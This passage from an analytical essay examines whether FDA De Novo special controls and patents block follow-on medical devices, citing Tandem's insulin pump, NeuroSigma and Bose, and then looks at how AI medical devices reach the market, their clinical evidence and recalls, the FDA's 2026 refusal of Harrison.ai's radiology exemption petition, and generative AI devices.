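The admission also matters less than Sherkow and Aboy imply because it is only evidence of infringement. Whether a product infringes depends on whether it uses the patented invention, not on what its maker told the FDA. The patent holder also can't easily stop the follower from seeking clearance. According to Lewin, the Federal Circuit has held that companies may make and test a patented device in order to seek 510(k) clearance. Sherkow and Aboy note that the FDA, unlike when it approves drugs, clears devices without waiting for patent disputes to end, which has let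 followers negotiate licences afterwards. A strong patent can still keep a rival off the market, with or without a De Novo decision.

### Tandem's insulin pump

Sherkow and Aboy's main example is the t:slim X2, an insulin pump from Tandem Diabetes Care that went through De Novo in 2019. The pump can take instructions from a separate device such as a smartphone. Its special controls require secure and reliable communication, including sharing information about the pump's state. Tandem owns more than 50 patents on its pump technology, one of which covers delivering a dose of medicine through a remote consumer device. They argue in the 2022 chapter that almost any follower would at least arguably infringe.

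But the FDA had already cleared a follower, the Omnipod DASH from Tandem's competitor Insulet, on 20 September 2019, the year before their first article appeared. The article does not mention the device. The chapter reports that Insulet told the FDA its technology differed from Tandem's but still met the performance requirements, a route that the "impossible path" argument omits.

Many more have followed. Innolitics' *QFG · Alternate Controller Enabled Insulin Infusion Pump* lists 28 devices by June 2026, 18 of them from seven companies other than Tandem, including Medtronic and Roche. Some reviews have been very quick. The FDA cleared a pump from Beta Bionics in June 2023 after 29 days, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

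The wording of the controls helps explain this. They require secure pairing, accurate data transmission and safe behaviour when the connection fails, but they mostly let the manufacturer choose the method. They also require each pump maker to have a process for sharing its interface specification with connected devices, which makes it easier for other companies to build controllers for the pump.

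Tandem's patents may still have had an effect. Fourteen of the 18 rival clearances date from July 2023 or later, so most competitors took more than four years to arrive. Some may have paid for licences or spent money on avoiding the patents, and FDA records would not show either. A company can also win clearance and then face a patent suit. But the prediction that followers would have no workable way to enter the market was wrong for this category.

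### Bose and NeuroSigma

One of Sherkow and Aboy's two shorter examples is Bose's self-fitting hearing aid, whose noise reduction depends partly on the direction of a sound. They argue that this directional sensitivity falls under the special control on electroacoustic performance and that a Bose patent covers it. By their own account, though, the companies at risk are those that want to use the same kind of noise reduction. A rival could presumably make a self-fitting hearing aid without it.

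NeuroSigma's Monarch, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by stimulating nerves through the skin, is a stronger example. Its special controls list electrical settings, and a NeuroSigma patent claims the same ranges of frequency, pulse length and current. Competitors can't design around the patent if the FDA requires them to use those settings, but they can if it only requires them to test and report their own. Sherkow and Aboy assume the stricter requirement, and their argument depends on it. They do not identify a company that either patent kept out.

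### Software patents and copyright

The patent trap should be weaker for software devices, and Aboy and colleagues also expect patent strategies to be less of a concern for them. As the 2022 chapter explains, courts and the patent office have found many software patents invalid since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Followers can also often write a different program that does the same job.

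Sherkow and Aboy worried more about copyright, because courts ask whether two programs are substantially similar, and a company that has claimed substantial equivalence to the FDA might find it hard to deny the similarity. But the two tests differ, because copyright protects how a program is written, while the FDA looks at what it is for and how well it works. The FDA found Samsung's ECG app equivalent to Apple's even though it runs on a different watch and operating system.

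Sherkow and Aboy also wrote the chapter before the Supreme Court ruled in *Google v. Oracle*, a dispute over the interfaces that let programs work together. In 2021 the Court decided that Google's copying was fair use, but did not decide whether copyright covers such interfaces. The ruling makes copyright less of a threat to followers that need to copy an interface, though it gives them no general right to copy code.

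### From "impossible" to "ambiguous"

Aboy's position has softened over the three works. In 2020, Sherkow and Aboy called the path impossible and expected examples like Tandem's to become commonplace. In 2022, they still described a trap but acknowledged Insulet's clearance and the weakness of software patents, and called for more research. By 2024, Aboy and colleagues called the overall effect on competition "ambiguous" and treated patents as one of several ways a first company might protect its position. Sherkow was not an author of the 2024 study, so the change may partly reflect different coauthors. The later view fits the evidence much better.

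The proposed remedies have changed less. All three works recommend that the FDA examine the special controls that applicants propose more closely. The 2020 article recommends that the agency check whether each control is necessary for safety and effectiveness and whether it overlaps with the device's core technology. It also suggests asking applicants whether an industry standard could replace the control, since standards are less likely to give one company control.

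The 2022 chapter shows a problem with that last suggestion, because patents can cover standards too. The FDA's evaluation of Tandem's pump refers to Bluetooth Low Energy, and any company that uses that standard needs a licence. This is usually manageable because the owners of such patents typically license them to everyone on fair terms.

Checking that a control is necessary would be worthwhile even if companies rarely abuse the process, because an unnecessary control wastes followers' money whether or not anyone has patented it. But the check would not help when a control is both necessary and patented. If only one range of electrical settings were safe, for example, the FDA would have to keep the requirement, and followers would need to license the patent or wait for it to expire.

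## Whether De Novo suits AI devices better than comparison with older ones

The special controls in a De Novo category apply to an AI device only if it enters that category. Aboy and colleagues argue that many AI devices never do, because the FDA clears them by comparison with older products that contain nothing like their software.

They say that in 510(k) review the FDA looks mainly at hardware: materials, energy use and general principles of operation. If a new device matches an old predicate in these respects and has the same intended use, the FDA can clear it even though its algorithm is entirely different. Their example is a digital cough detector, which the FDA cleared with a medical magnetic tape recorder as the predicate.

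Much of what is new in modern devices is in the algorithm. Aboy and colleagues therefore recommend that the FDA consider algorithms and their training data when it compares technological characteristics. Reviewers would then ask whether a new algorithm raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it did, the maker would need De Novo classification or premarket approval (PMA).

The FDA could probably do this without a change in the law. According to the study, reviewers already compare the designs of the two devices, which could include their algorithms. The difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Nearly every competitor writes its own algorithm, so if every new algorithm ruled out a 510(k), there would be hardly any follow-on AI devices.

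The tape recorder example is memorable, but Aboy and colleagues don't name the cough device or say how its maker tested it. An old predicate doesn't prove that the FDA ignored the new software.

### How AI devices reach the market

Of the 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k), according to Alshahrani. Another 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were PMAs.

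The high 510(k) share is weak evidence for the claim, because 510(k) is the usual route for devices of all kinds and each new type needs only one De Novo decision. De Novo seems more common among AI devices than among other devices, accounting for 2.5% of the AI list compared with 0.4% of the devices Everhart and colleagues counted across eight specialties.

For many AI products, an older predicate is also a sensible choice. An older scanner, for example, is the obvious comparison for a new one. About a quarter of the authorizations are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, in which AI typically reduces noise or helps with positioning.

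Alshahrani's data on product codes support the claim better. Eighty codes first appeared on the AI list between January 2023 and June 2026. The list has only 28 De Novo grants and PMAs from that period, so at least 52 of the codes must have arrived through a 510(k). The FDA may have created some of these codes within existing regulations. Still, this is what one would expect if makers were mostly fitting new uses of AI into existing categories.

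### Predicates with and without AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger studied AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 and traced more than a third of them to predicates without AI. They found that the AI's task often changed along a chain of predicates, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern. Like Aboy and colleagues, they want the FDA to pay more attention to the distinctive features of AI when judging equivalence.

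The proportion had hardly changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified the main predicate for 155 of the AI devices cleared in 2024. Their counts imply that 53 of the 155 (34%) relied on a predicate without AI. The true figure may be lower, because they counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete.

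But most of the predicates were recent. Their median age was 2.2 years, or 2.8 years for those without AI, and the oldest dated from 2006. A tape recorder is therefore far from typical as a direct predicate. However, Almarie and colleagues examined only direct predicates, and a two-year-old predicate may itself descend from a much older device.

Only 4 of the 141 different predicates were De Novo devices. Aboy and colleagues hope De Novo will supply the 510(k) system with modern predicates. If it does, it must do so mostly through follow-on devices that later companies cite as predicates.

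Newer categories can also come to include quite different products. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicates of radiology software that detects or diagnoses disease. One chain began with OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture software that received a De Novo grant in 2018. Two of the three products that used it directly as a predicate are designed to detect breast cancer. In another chain, a manufacturer claimed that its software for coronary artery disease was equivalent to software for breast lesions, apparently because both analyse ultrasound images.

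A De Novo decision does not guarantee that later devices will be compared with closely similar ones. The FDA defined these categories by what the software does with an image, so a breast-cancer product and a fracture product can fall into the same category even though they need completely different test data. Patient protection depends on the tests the FDA requires for each new use.

### Clinical evidence and recalls

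Public evidence of testing is patchy. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices on its list by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218, and left it unclear for the other 180. They described only 12 of the 505 studies as randomized trials, although about half of the documents gave no study design.

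By then, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The recall rates below come from the study's counts.

| AI devices | Number | Recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No study, or unclear | 398 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices without a reported study had almost three times the recall rate of the others, but this does not show that missing studies caused the recalls. Products with hardware had nearly six times the recall rate of pure software, and many of those recalls may have had nothing to do with an algorithm. If hardware products also report fewer clinical studies, that alone could explain much of the difference between devices with and without a reported study. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI part of a device.

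The recalls also do not show that De Novo devices are safer. None of the 22 in the sample had a recall, but at the overall rate only about one would have.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, set a higher standard by looking for trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured such outcomes. They found trials only through links on FDA summary pages, so they would have missed any others. They also acknowledge that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight.

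Abulibdeh and colleagues partly blame 510(k) for this gap and contrast it with De Novo, which requires independent evidence. But De Novo doesn't require evidence of better patient outcomes either. The studies behind Apple's ECG app and Viz.ai's stroke software didn't measure those outcomes. Sending more AI devices through De Novo would probably produce more evidence about each new type, but few trials that test whether patients live longer.

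### The FDA's refusal to exempt radiology AI

A dispute in 2026 gave a rare view of how the FDA reviews AI software. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, had asked the agency to let experienced companies skip 510(k) review for some products. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the petition covered software that detects abnormalities on scans, helps diagnose them or alerts doctors to urgent cases. A company would need at least one earlier clearance for a related product, and would have to monitor its software after launch and train users. The existing special controls would still apply.

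The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports several reasons:

- A past clearance shows that one product met the standard, not that its maker will develop the next one properly.
- The expertise, data and reference standards for one medical use may not suit another, and detecting a lesion requires different tests from diagnosing it.
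- Users can't always notice errors. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a false alarm from a correct one.
- The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan.

The agency also cited its experience with one product code for this kind of software. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared under that code, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had authorization for similar software.

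At least for radiology software, this contradicts the claim that 510(k) review focuses mainly on hardware. These products have no materials or energy use to compare, and the FDA repeatedly delayed them over evidence of how well they worked. The clinical tests required for ECG and sleep apnoea software are further evidence against the claim.

However, all of these examples come from categories that the FDA created or revised with software in mind. Three of the four device types in the petition began with De Novo decisions in 2017 and 2018. The fourth, medical image analysers, was in Class III until the FDA moved it to Class II with an order in the Federal Register (2020). The claim may still be right about older categories like the tape recorder's. If so, the radiology cases strengthen the argument for De Novo, because they show the FDA examining software closely once it has a suitable category.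 They also show that the FDA can create such a category without De Novo, by reclassifying an existing type of device.

Aboy and colleagues also recommend more than testing an algorithm's performance. A test shows how well the software did on a particular set of cases, but the training data can help reveal where it is likely to fail. Youssef and colleagues reviewed 98 radiology products and found no public instructions for how experts had labelled the images. Only one company gave access to its training data. The FDA sees more than it publishes, so outsiders can't tell how closely it examines training data and labelling.

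### Is the review needless for proven makers?

Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the holds. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it argues that if even companies with earlier clearances keep running into problems, the FDA's expectations may be wrong. It attributes the holds to the testing problems "in most cases", while Carey reports those problems in every case.

The company mainly objects that the FDA's evidence requirements don't suit software that looks for many conditions at once. It describes systems that evaluate more than 100 findings on a scan, while its own nine US clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. It wants the FDA to rely more on tests of the software alone, and less on expensive studies in which several radiologists read the same set of cases. It also wants the agency to accept more data from other countries.

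The holds could mean that the FDA is catching weak products or that it is demanding unnecessary work from good ones. To tell which, we would need to know how often a hold led a company to correct a real fault. Records of when companies remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to FDA comments would help, but Harrison.ai notes that the FDA doesn't systematically track these changes.

The petition's terms were too loose in any case. A company with one clearance for detecting fractures could have launched software for diagnosing breast cancer without a new 510(k), even though the two tasks require different data and expertise. Carey reports that most public comments opposed the petition. The radiologists' society RSNA agreed that the problems raised in the petition were legitimate but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

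The FDA suggested a narrower option, the predetermined change control plan, in which a company gets certain software updates approved in advance. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had such plans. Harrison.ai welcomes them but says they don't reduce the evidence needed for software that reports many findings.

### Generative AI and new categories

Aboy and colleagues expect FDA guidance and the standard for substantial equivalence to affect De Novo use more than the pace of invention does. The AI figures fit this view. Alshahrani counts 335 AI authorizations in 2025, up from 235 in 2024, but De Novo grants for AI devices have averaged only about six a year since the start of 2023. The figures would also fit the simpler explanation that most AI makers now have a suitable predicate.

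Generative AI, which produces new text or images, could provide a test of the two explanations. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device that uses it, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The first makers of such devices will therefore have to either argue that their products are equivalent to conventional devices or request a new category.

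In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and evaluate them before sale. The agency said these devices may pose risks that traditional software and other AI devices don't. If the FDA decides that those risks raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, conventional AI devices can't serve as predicates, and the first generative products will need De Novo or a PMA.

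Whether De Novo is the better route may depend on the product. A generative model that only flags suspected strokes would have the same intended use as software already on sale, so its maker could plausibly argue for a 510(k). A predicate would be much harder to find for a chatbot that diagnoses whatever symptoms a patient describes, and the chatbot might also be too risky for De Novo.
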